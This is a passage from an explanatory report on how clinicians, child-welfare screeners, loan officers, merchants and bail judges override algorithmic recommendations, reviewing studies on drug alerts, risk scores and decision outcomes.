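The nearly hard stop also delayed treatment. The trial ended early, in February 2007, because four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had not received a drug they needed on time. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported that the delays lasted up to three days. Penn Medicine said none of the four patients was harmed. But in an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston called the antibiotic delays especially concerning. The antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections,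 and he judged that going without it was riskier for these patients than taking it with warfarin.

Strom thought that prescribers had probably been distracted partway through the order and had not made the call. The screen accepted only one exception, the prevention of Pneumocystis pneumonia. For any other legitimate need, such as treating an existing infection, the prescriber had to reach a second person. Strom estimated that some 300 patients a year at the two hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for legitimate reasons.

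The trial's main measure could not have revealed the delays. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so a prescriber who forgot to phone about a patient who needed both drugs was recorded as having responded correctly. The delays were found through separate monitoring, which the university's ethics board had required because it was confident in the nearly hard stop and worried about the patients who would not get it.

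If clinicians facing the nearly hard stop had responded like the control group, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have ended as desired, instead of 111. The stop therefore prevented or postponed roughly 85 orders, or about 21 for each patient whose treatment it delayed. Whether this justified the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled, and how badly, which the desired-response figures don't measure.

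Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, where there is no alternative. His example was isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, prescribed to a pregnant woman. Under the threshold model of friction, overriding should be hard only if nearly every override would be a mistake. The warfarin combination did not meet that condition, even though Strom counted it among the very few interactions that research has shown to matter.

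Hospitals can also choose an override that takes more effort than a click but less than a phone call. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, physicians override some interaction alerts by entering a password, a design that Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues studied in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (2015). Strom suggested that a somewhat simpler procedure might reduce the delays. In *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices advises hospitals to involve physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops, so that staff have less reason to work around them.

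Gentler alerts may be enough in many cases. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies, and 58 found that alerts improved prescribing, including all four that tested only passive alerts. These results probably overstate the benefit, because eight of the 13 randomized trials found one, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies, and most of the studies fell short on the reviewers' quality criteria. None of the four passive-alert studies was randomized. Fewer than a dozen of the 69 studies measured what happened to patients.

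### What clinicians type when they must give a reason

Asking prescribers for a reason when they override an alert is a popular compromise. It is meant to make them stop and think, but the first Strom trial suggests it may not. The reason is also meant to tell the pharmacist why the order is safe, and the records from the veterans' medical centers cast doubt on whether it does.

Grizzle and colleagues collected 291,890 overrides over a year, 72 percent of them for critical drug interactions. The system required a reason for each critical override, yet 53 percent of the reasons were blank, probably because the software accepted a press of the space bar or the enter key as an answer. The researchers counted a reason as useful to the pharmacist if it showed that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had acted to limit the danger. Only 20 percent of critical overrides came with such a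 reason. Many prescribers wrote that the patient had been taking the combination, but not whether the patient had tolerated it.

Some of the reasons may also have been written about other alerts. When a prescriber triggered several alerts in one session and at least one was critical, the system prompted for a single comment and recorded it against all of them.

Grizzle and colleagues suggested replacing free text with drop-down menus. Menus make reasons easier to count, but a 2019 study summarized by AHRQ PSNet, the US government's patient-safety website, found 177 different override reasons across ten clinical sites, many of them irrelevant to drug interactions. At the Saudi hospitals, where prescribers could choose from a menu, 37.7 percent of overrides still had no recorded reason.

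It may be better for the software to act on the reason a prescriber gives for an override. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons in Poly and colleagues' review, but giving that reason doesn't ensure that the monitoring happens. Grizzle and colleagues proposed that the software generate reminders for laboratory tests when a patient needs monitoring. They also proposed that once a prescriber has given an acceptable reason for a particular patient, the alert should not return at every refill. Prescribers would then have a motive to answer properly, because it would save them time later.

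### Overrides as training data

In *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the company Altitude propose using overrides to retrain the AI systems that make clinical recommendations. Their proposal borrows from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a chatbot's answers and developers train the model toward the answers those people prefer. A doctor who replaces a recommended treatment has made a similar comparison. She is also an expert, and the hospital can later see how the patient fared.

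The proposal sorts overrides into five types, because each calls for a different correction:

- Context: the clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not. Developers should add that kind of information to the system's picture of the patient.
- Judgment: the clinician has the same information and disagrees. The recommendation itself may need to change.
- Workflow: the clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools. The system should learn nothing from this.
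- Protocol: a local rule takes precedence. Developers should add the rule.
- Capability: the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. She may need support, and the recommendation may be right.

The last type is the reason for most of the mathematics. Suppose the system recommends that primary care clinicians start a certain heart-failure drug, and 35 out of 50 refer the patient to a cardiologist instead because they have never started the drug themselves. A system that counted every override equally would conclude that the recommendation was bad and stop making it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. To prevent it, they model the probability that a clinician prefers her own choice *a* to the recommendation *r* as

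*P* = σ(*β* × [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*r*)]), with *β* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*κ*.

Here *R* is the value of each action for that patient under the clinic's payment arrangements, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. *κ* is the clinician's estimated skill in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. A higher *κ* raises *β*, which makes the clinician more likely to choose the better action and gives her choices more weight in training.

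The choice of constants can change the outcome, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the 35 clinicians who override have a skill of 0.2 and the 15 who accept have a skill of 0.9. Each response counts as a vote with weight *β* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × skill, and *β*₁ is 1. If *β*₀ is 0.1, the overrides weigh 10.5 and the acceptances 15, so the system keeps the recommendation. If *β*₀ is 0.5, the overrides weigh 24.5 and the acceptances 21, so the system suppresses a correct recommendation.

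The skill estimates are also circular. The system rates clinicians by how well its current model of good treatment predicts their choices, updates the model with those ratings, and repeats. Clinicians who agree with the system therefore tend to look skilled, which gives their agreement more weight. Singh and colleagues recognize this and would check the result against patients' outcomes. That check requires careful causal analysis, because sicker patients may get different treatment and do worse whatever the clinician decides. Singh and colleagues also warn that if skilled clinicians share a bias, the weighting will amplify it.

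Hurried and mistaken clicks are a more basic problem. Clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so the software has to infer the type from patterns and whatever reasons people enter. Judging by the blank fields and shared comments in the veterans' records, that evidence can be poor. If prescribers dismiss an alert out of habit 95 times in 100, a system that treats those clicks as considered judgments will learn to stop showing it. Nobody can then override it, so no new data will reveal the mistake. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem and recommend showing some suppressed recommendations periodically and auditing what the system has stopped recommending.

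The method's designers intended it for chronic disease, where clinicians see the same patients for months or years and can see the results. They think one-off hospital alerts provide much less information. They have not yet published tests of the method's predictions, so the strongest part of the proposal is its account of what could go wrong.

### Reducing the number of alerts

A hospital can also keep overrides easy and send fewer useless alerts. Sometimes this takes only ordinary maintenance. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert meant for staff admitting patients to the hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. New software can make the problem worse. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive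 Care Unit*, found that a commercial system had much higher rates of both alerts and overrides than the hospital's older system.

A machine-learning model can filter more selectively by learning what prescribers normally order for similar patients and flagging only the unusual orders. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that one such system, MedGuard, raised alerts on 2.28 percent of 438,596 prescriptions and that clinicians accepted 56.55 percent of those alerts. This is far above the usual acceptance rate for drug alerts. However, clinicians could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which may leave the prescription unchanged. The study also had no comparison group.

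Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses another system, MedAware. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based system, and that its alerts were five times as clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is presumably a rate per alert. If so, MedAware led to only about 8 changes for every 100 under the older system. Many of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, but a hospital would need to check this before switching off the older alerts.

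MedAware can also find problems that fixed rules miss. At two academic medical centers in Boston, the existing system would not have generated 68.2 percent of MedAware's 10,668 alerts, and reviewers judged 79.7 percent of a random sample clinically valid. The two kinds of system may therefore work better together than alone, although combining them would increase the number of alerts again.

Other filters are at an earlier stage. HELIOT, a prototype for allergy alerts, checks whether a patient has tolerated the drug before. It outperformed conventional rules on a set of synthetic patients, according to *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026). Some developers have built filters that learn how each prescriber responds to alerts, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) found evidence for them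 only from single sites. Such a filter could spare an experienced specialist many pointless interruptions, but it could also stop showing a careless prescriber the warnings she has been ignoring.

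## Child-abuse hotline screening: workers who overrode wrong scores

For about a year and a half, a software fault at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania sometimes caused the wrong risk score to be displayed for a family. Researchers later worked out the correct scores, which let them check whether workers had followed the wrong ones. By contrast, to judge whether a doctor was right to dismiss a drug alert, researchers usually have to reread the patient's chart and form their own opinion.

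The hotline serves Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Teachers, relatives and others call to report suspected abuse or neglect, and staff decide whether to send an investigator to the family. The law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse or bodily injury, but staff may close the others without a visit. If they wrongly close a report, a child may be hurt, but a needless investigation can also traumatize a family.

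### The tool and the rule for high scores

In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a risk score from hundreds of items in public records. The first version combined two statistical models. One estimated how likely a child was to be reported again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Both models used records of demographics, earlier child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal justice and mental health care for the people named in the report, but not what the caller had just alleged.

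Each model gave each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screen displayed only the highest. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the routine. A caseworker takes the call, looks up the family's records, recommends whether to investigate, and only then runs the tool. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision.

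If any child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the report a mandatory investigation. Caseworkers could not override this label, but supervisors could by documenting a reason. Supervisors already made the final decision on every report, so the extra work was mainly writing down the reason. They declined to investigate 21.0 percent of the children with this label, a far lower override rate than for most drug alerts.

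The second version was introduced in late 2018. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), it estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. It no longer predicts new reports or uses records of public benefits. It now considers the broad type of allegation and has a matching default against investigating some low-scoring reports. The county's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as still in use.

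### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

The fault was in the software that fetched the family's records. Some queries returned zero when the correct value was a larger number or a yes, so the model could score a family with a history as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from corrected records and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most pairs were equal or close, but some were far apart. A few of the differences had causes other than the fault, such as a change in who was suspected of harming the child.

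The researchers used reports from January 2015 to December 2017, which covered 19 months before the tool was in use and 17 months after. They left out reports that had no score or on which workers had no choice. This left 11,802 reports, with 27,575 entries because one report can name several children.

The researchers first checked whether workers used the tool, since people who ignore every score will also ignore the wrong ones. Workers investigated about 45 percent of cases both before and after the tool arrived. But among cases whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent, and they investigated fewer of the low-scoring cases.

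The main test compared cases with similar displayed scores. Workers investigated these cases at different rates depending on whether the score was right, which they would not have done if they had simply followed it. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases in which it was too low and around 30 percent of the others. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

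Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They overrode the mandatory label more often when it was a mistake, but still investigated 57 percent of those cases, compared with 66 percent of all cases labelled mandatory. In the lower score ranges, they showed no clear sign of correcting overestimates. Workers may have corrected underestimates better because a long history in the records gives them a definite reason to distrust a low score, whereas a high score is harder to dismiss when doing so could leave a child unprotected.

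The results do not show that anyone noticed the fault. A worker who read the records carefully and ignored the score would have produced much the same pattern, because the records were correct. The rise from 58 to 71 percent suggests that workers did respond to the tool, yet the displayed score seems to have made little difference in those same high-risk cases. The tool may have led workers to look harder at family histories in general. The study's design cannot confirm this, because the county gave the tool to everyone at once.

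### Did the workers make better decisions?

A corrected score is still a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a worker was right. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what investigators did after visiting the families. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited. They opened a case for 15 percent of other families with displayed scores in that range. This suggests that the workers had picked out families who needed help.

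However, nobody knows what investigators would have found in the homes they did not visit. Let *s* be the share of reports that workers investigate and *a* the share of investigated families who need services. The share of all reported families who need services can then be anywhere from

*sa* to *sa* + (1 − *s*),

depending on whether none or all of the unvisited families need them. For the underestimated cases, with *s* at about 0.6 and *a* at about 0.5, the range is 30 to 70 percent. For the others, with *s* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.15, it is 4.5 to 74.5 percent. The extremes are unlikely, but the ranges overlap so much that the visits alone cannot prove that workers sent investigators to the right families. The decision to open a case is also a judgment by the same agency.

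### What the workers knew that the model did not

The workers had heard the allegation and could open the records from which the tool should have drawn its inputs. Many had learned the job before the tool existed. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, people had only the facts the model had already used, and their corrections added little. De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to independent information was a main reason the hotline workers did well.

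They also point out that the tool gave no explanation for its scores. A list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have led workers to stop opening the records and so repeat the tool's mistakes.

Experience may be harder to preserve than access to records. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without a tool. Following the scores is fine when they are right, but if new staff never learn to judge a report without a score, a later fault in the tool could do more damage than the first.

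Researchers who visited the Allegheny office in 2021 saw several broken-leg cases. In one, described by Cheng and colleagues, a judge had asked the agency to look into the family of a child in custody. The family had many earlier reports and had used mental health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already locked up and an investigation would achieve nothing. In another case, the score was only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use by the mother, young children, untreated dental problems and a recent truancy case. The caseworker said one or two of these alone would not have been enough.

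### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Workers who can correct a score can also bring their own prejudices to the decision, and in some courts judges' departures from risk scores have widened racial gaps. Cheng and colleagues tested whether the same happened in Allegheny County. They compared workers' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with those of a hypothetical system that investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no one else. They used corrected scores throughout.

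Shortly before the paper's presentation, the county supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in their *Extended Analysis*. The table gives the revised shares of children whom the county investigated or would have investigated. It also includes a stricter hypothetical rule, under which the county would investigate only the children with the mandatory label.

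| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The workers' decisions were much less unequal than the tool's would have been. Part of the difference between 7.1 and 17.9 may come from the cutoff of 15, which would have sent investigators to about 59 percent of these children, while the workers chose about 47 percent. But the stricter rule would have led to far fewer investigations than the workers' decisions and still produced a wider gap.

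The workers did not clearly improve on their earlier record. Their gap was 7.8 points before they had the tool and 7.1 afterwards, and other things may also have changed. The safest reading is that they kept the tool from widening the gap.

A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since a higher rate of investigation may be justified if one group of children is in greater danger. To settle this, researchers would need a good measure of which decisions were right. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a closed report as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers in the original data but 2 points less accurate in the revised data, and the researchers concluded that they could not say which was better. A more basic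 problem with the measure is that an investigation makes removal more likely, so the decision affects the outcome used to judge it.

When asked how they had narrowed the gap, most workers did not describe a deliberate effort. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome." Several workers said they ignored race, but five caseworkers said they considered it because they thought people were too quick to report Black families and the records reflected this. Others discounted long histories of contact with public services, which are more common among Black families.

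### Why workers disagree with a score, and why they give in

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues examined the workers' reasons more closely in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. These were apparently the same 13 people as in the study by Cheng and colleagues, so the two sets of interviews should not count as independent evidence.

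Some disagreements with the score were about facts. Separated parents may report each other repeatedly during a custody fight, and each report can raise the score. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the file included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Other disagreements were about the purpose of the decision. Workers wanted to know whether a child was safe now, and many saw little use in a two-year forecast of foster care. Comparing their accuracy with the tool's on that forecast therefore judges them on something they were not trying to predict.

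The workers also misunderstood parts of the tool. The county had told them little about how it worked, partly to prevent them from manipulating the inputs, so they guessed at scores together and changed entries to see how the score moved. Many of their guesses were right. But some believed that every extra person in a report raised the score, when additional children lowered it. Some still thought that receiving welfare counted against a family, although the tool had stopped using those records in 2018. (Other records common among poor families could have a similar effect.) A worker who corrects for a bias the developers have already removed may introduce a new error.

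At monthly meetings, an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the mandatory label, and some workers believed there was an unspoken limit. Several said they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgment. The written reason for an override was supposed to make supervisors think and to tell the developers about errors, but supervisors found it tedious and doubted that anyone used it. The answers they did get were often explanations of why the score had been right. Some workers stopped giving feedback and believed they disagreed less often than before.

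A falling override rate at this hotline could therefore mean that the tool has improved, that workers have learned to trust it, or that they have given up. One call screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation, but they then watched her switch from closing a report to investigating it. She said she had to because the score was high, although it was not high enough for the mandatory label.

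Mid-range scores had less influence because workers did not know what to do with them. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found the same in transcripts of discussions among caseworkers, who paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded the rest. They rarely changed a decision to match a score. When their decisions differed from the score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, though they did not object to algorithms on principle.

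### A randomized trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the best evidence that the tool can be useful even though workers rarely change their minds to match a score. It reports a randomized trial of a similar tool, from the same developers, in a large Colorado county. That tool also scored the risk of foster care from 1 to 20 without using the current allegation. But the county set no score at which an investigation became the default, and workers did not have to consult the tool.

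The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Each weekday, teams of about five workers discussed new reports and agreed on which families to investigate. The workers could see the scores for about half of the households, chosen at random, and they recorded looking at them in at least 73 percent of those cases.

Grimon and Mills then obtained statewide hospital records. These largely avoid the problem of the unvisited homes, because hospitals record a child's visit whether or not anyone investigated the family. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 3 fewer per 100 children, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). An index that combined injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which just met the standard (*p* =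 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. In both groups, the chance of an investigation hardly depended on the score. The teams instead got better at choosing families on grounds other than the score. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 percent otherwise. Children whose reports the teams closed also seemed to come to less harm afterwards, which suggests the teams had become better at recognizing the safer homes.

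A possible explanation comes from the teams' notes, which more often mentioned siblings, custody, and changes since earlier reports when workers could see the scores. The score summarized the family's history, which may have left the team more time to consider the new allegation. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills could not rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the family's past.

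In this trial the tool may also have corrected a bias among the workers. Without scores, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, but with scores the rates were similar. But only 170 Black children took part, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to narrow, though this could be due to chance.

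Hospital records miss untreated injuries and do not measure the distress that an unnecessary investigation causes. Still, the trial shows that how often people follow a tool's scores is a poor guide to whether the tool helps them. It also raises doubts about Allegheny's mandatory label. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had forced workers to investigate high-scoring children, and concluded that letting workers see the scores and make their own choices was probably better for children and fairer. That estimate depends on statistical assumptions, because the law and practical constraints ruled out a trial group where the algorithm decided alone.

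## Lending, retail and bail: results when professionals have the final say

Most attempts to find out whether overrides improve decisions are missing the outcomes of some cases. Nobody learns whether an applicant refused by a lender would have repaid, or whether a defendant jailed until trial would have come to court. The child-welfare researchers had the same problem with the homes that investigators did not visit.

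The problem affects some overrides much more than others. If a loan officer approves an applicant the algorithm recommended rejecting, the lender will eventually find out whether she repays. But the lender will never find out whether an applicant would have repaid if the officer rejected her against the algorithm's recommendation. A lender that judges officers only by the default rate on their loans will therefore notice when they are too generous but not when they are too strict.

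To test whether overrides improve results, some researchers use old cases with known outcomes, and others randomly select which overrides take effect. In courts, where neither method is practical, researchers compare judges who receive similar defendants.

### Bankers and AI investment advice

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. They used past loans from a lending platform, so they knew which borrowers had defaulted. Their AI model predicted default from seven facts, including the borrower's income and the loan's purpose, and was correct about 73 percent of the time.

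Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. They had the final say on whether to recommend each loan and earned money for correct recommendations. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30 percent of cases. The bankers were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. They had little to add because they saw only the seven facts the model used. A study of this size could also have missed a modest gain or loss in accuracy.

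The researchers then gave the advice to 130 of the bank's customers, who had €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. They told some customers that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI. On the four loans where both sources gave the same advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79 percent of the time when a banker was involved and 68 percent when the AI was alone. Across all ten loans, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between customers and between the two sets of advice.

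A third group received the bankers' advice without knowing that an AI had helped, and followed it about as often. Customers therefore don't seem to have expected a banker and an AI to be more accurate together. From this and a later online experiment, Yang and colleagues concluded that people mostly found a human's involvement reassuring.

The researchers estimate that customers who heard that a banker was involved also earned about 45 percent more. That estimate compares the logarithms of payoffs, which give great weight to investments that lose nearly everything, so average earnings in euros may have risen by much less. The extra trust helped customers because both sources were right on seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could harm customers if the AI is unreliable.

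The customers' results provide little evidence about what happens when a single banker overrides the AI. For each loan, the researchers passed on the bankers' most common recommendation, which filtered out any one banker's unusual judgments.

### Loan officers who could see the algorithm's reasons

In another experiment, described in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2026), loan officers decided on applications alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information the officers had about applicants and whether they could see the main reasons for the algorithm's recommendation. The final decisions were better than both the officers' first decisions and the algorithm's recommendations. Tian Lu of Arizona State University reports in *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a summary of his research, that this held for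 both approvals and denials.

Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already very accurate and that officers were usually right to follow it. The improvement came from the fairly small number of cases where they corrected its mistakes. Officers made worse decisions when they disagreed with it too often. The most useful overrides came when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other or the facts of the case. For example, the algorithm might reject an applicant while listing mostly favorable facts about her.

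When loan officers could see the reasons for the system's recommendation, they chose better when to disagree with it, though they did not disagree much more often. They refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more who would default. The reasons helped only when officers also had plenty of information about the applicant. With limited information, showing the reasons reduced the benefit of officers and the system working together, perhaps because officers had too little to check the reasons against.

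According to ASU News, the officers were "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. The experiment varied the information and the explanations, so it doesn't show that a lender should urge its staff to disagree more.

In a separate paper, Lu and Zhang describe field experiments they ran with a Chinese microlending platform. The table gives the default rates reported in the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Better together* (2025). The 70 or so facts about each applicant included unusual ones, such as cellphone use and spending on online games.

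| Who made the decision | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Loan officers before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Loan officers with about 70 facts per applicant | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the same facts | 5.2% |
| Loan officers with the same facts, the AI and its explanation | 3.1% |

The officers improved on the AI only when they had both the large set of facts and the explanation. They also reduced a gender bias. The AI had relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, and officers who saw the explanation reconsidered some of its decisions.

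A default rate covers only the loans a lender makes, so a lender can lower it by refusing more people. The drop from 5.2 to 3.1 percent could therefore reflect better judgment, greater caution or both. The study by Wang, Zhang and Lu is stronger evidence on this point because it also counted good applicants whom officers refused.

### Merchants who kept products on the shelf

Retailers can measure the effect of overrides more directly, because a chain can follow a buyer's decision in one store and ignore it in another. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied an American auto parts chain. Its algorithm used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to recommend which products to remove from each store. The chain's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations.

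George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a 12-month trial at a retail chain, covering more than 30,000 products. The chain followed its buyers' overrides in some stores and the algorithm in a random selection of others.

On average, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent, but they raised it by more than 23 percent for products new to the market. The buyers lost money on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

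New parts have no sales history for an algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts through a dealership, so an independent retailer sees little of the early demand. The manufacturers who supply the dealerships see that demand, and the retailer's buyers talk to them regularly.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, where merchants could change the sales forecast that an inventory algorithm used to work out the stock. Profits were 4.92 percent higher than under full automation. In Herrmann's scheme, these merchants corrected the data behind a decision, whereas the buyers in the first experiment replaced the decision itself. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the contrast does not prove that correcting the data is better.

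The gains were concentrated in a few products. Kesavan and colleagues divided the products into ten groups by gross margin, the profit each product had brought in the year before. The top two groups accounted for 97 percent of the total gain. Some concentration was inevitable, since these two groups also supplied about 83 percent of the gross margin. But in some of the lower groups, the merchants' changes reduced profits.

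### Judges who departed from bail recommendations

In most American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode 18 percent of its recommendations.

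Judges may override because they want to release more or fewer people than the algorithm's designers did, or because they disagree about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. The measure for judge *j* is

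Δ*ⱼ* = *Mⱼ* − *Aⱼ*,

where *Mⱼ* is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and *Aⱼ* is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had chosen the same number. A positive Δ*ⱼ* means the judge chose worse than the algorithm. A judge who is simply more lenient than the algorithm, but ranks defendants in the same order, gets a zero.

*Aⱼ* is hard to estimate because the algorithm would have released some people whom judges detained, and no one observed how those people would have behaved if released. The researchers could have assumed the best or the worst about all of them, but then the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 percent.

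They solved this by using the court's rotating shifts, which send similar defendants to stricter and more lenient judges almost at random. As an invented example, take all defendants below a certain risk score. One judge releases 80 percent of them, and 14 percent of those released get into trouble. Another releases 90 percent, and 15 percent of those released get into trouble. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see 16 percent get into trouble, which is the estimate for the whole group. The researchers repeated this with many judges and many cutoffs. The method works only if the trend continues, but they got similar results when they extended the trend in different ways. Many judges also released nearly everyone with a low score, so for those defendants the trend had to be extended only a short way.

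On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than random choice. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were fairer.

Judges might have had other aims, such as preventing violence even if more people missed court, so the researchers also looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and arrests for violent crimes. They then weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The results were similar in each case, and across defendants of different races, ages and levels of education. The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the comparison fairer than it would be for sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims.

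### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

An earlier review, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The bail judges and the car-parts buyers fit this pattern, but the Chinese loan officers do not. The AI alone had half the officers' default rate, yet they still seem to have improved on it, so knowing which is better on average isn't enough to predict whether combining them will help.

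Private information, meaning relevant facts the algorithm lacks, explains more. The car-parts buyers had it for new products but had very little for old ones. In medicine, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that extra information about the patient improved radiologists' performance, while AI predictions did not on average.

But private information can still make a decision worse. Kesavan and colleagues show why with a short calculation. Let *e* be the error in the algorithm's forecast and *a* the merchant's adjustment to it. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

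Var(*e*) + Var(*a*) + 2 Cov(*e*, *a*).

The adjustment reduces the variance only if Cov(*e*, *a*) is less than −½ Var(*a*). This means merchants must push the forecast in the right direction reliably enough to make up for the noise their own guesses add. In the experiment, Var(*a*) was about 2,361 and the covariance about −2,065, well below the required −1,181, so the merchants reduced the variance. For new products, they cut the average squared error by more than half, from 5.98 to 2.35 on the researchers' scale, but for established products it hardly changed.

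Skilled and unskilled judges differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. Angelova and colleagues built a model of each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The skilled judges did better than the model of their decisions, which suggests that whatever else they noticed was useful. The unskilled judges did worse than their model, so the extra information mostly added noise to their decisions.

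The unskilled judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs that the court's pretrial officers had noted. After a defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable fall in misconduct. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than skilled judges did, while skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

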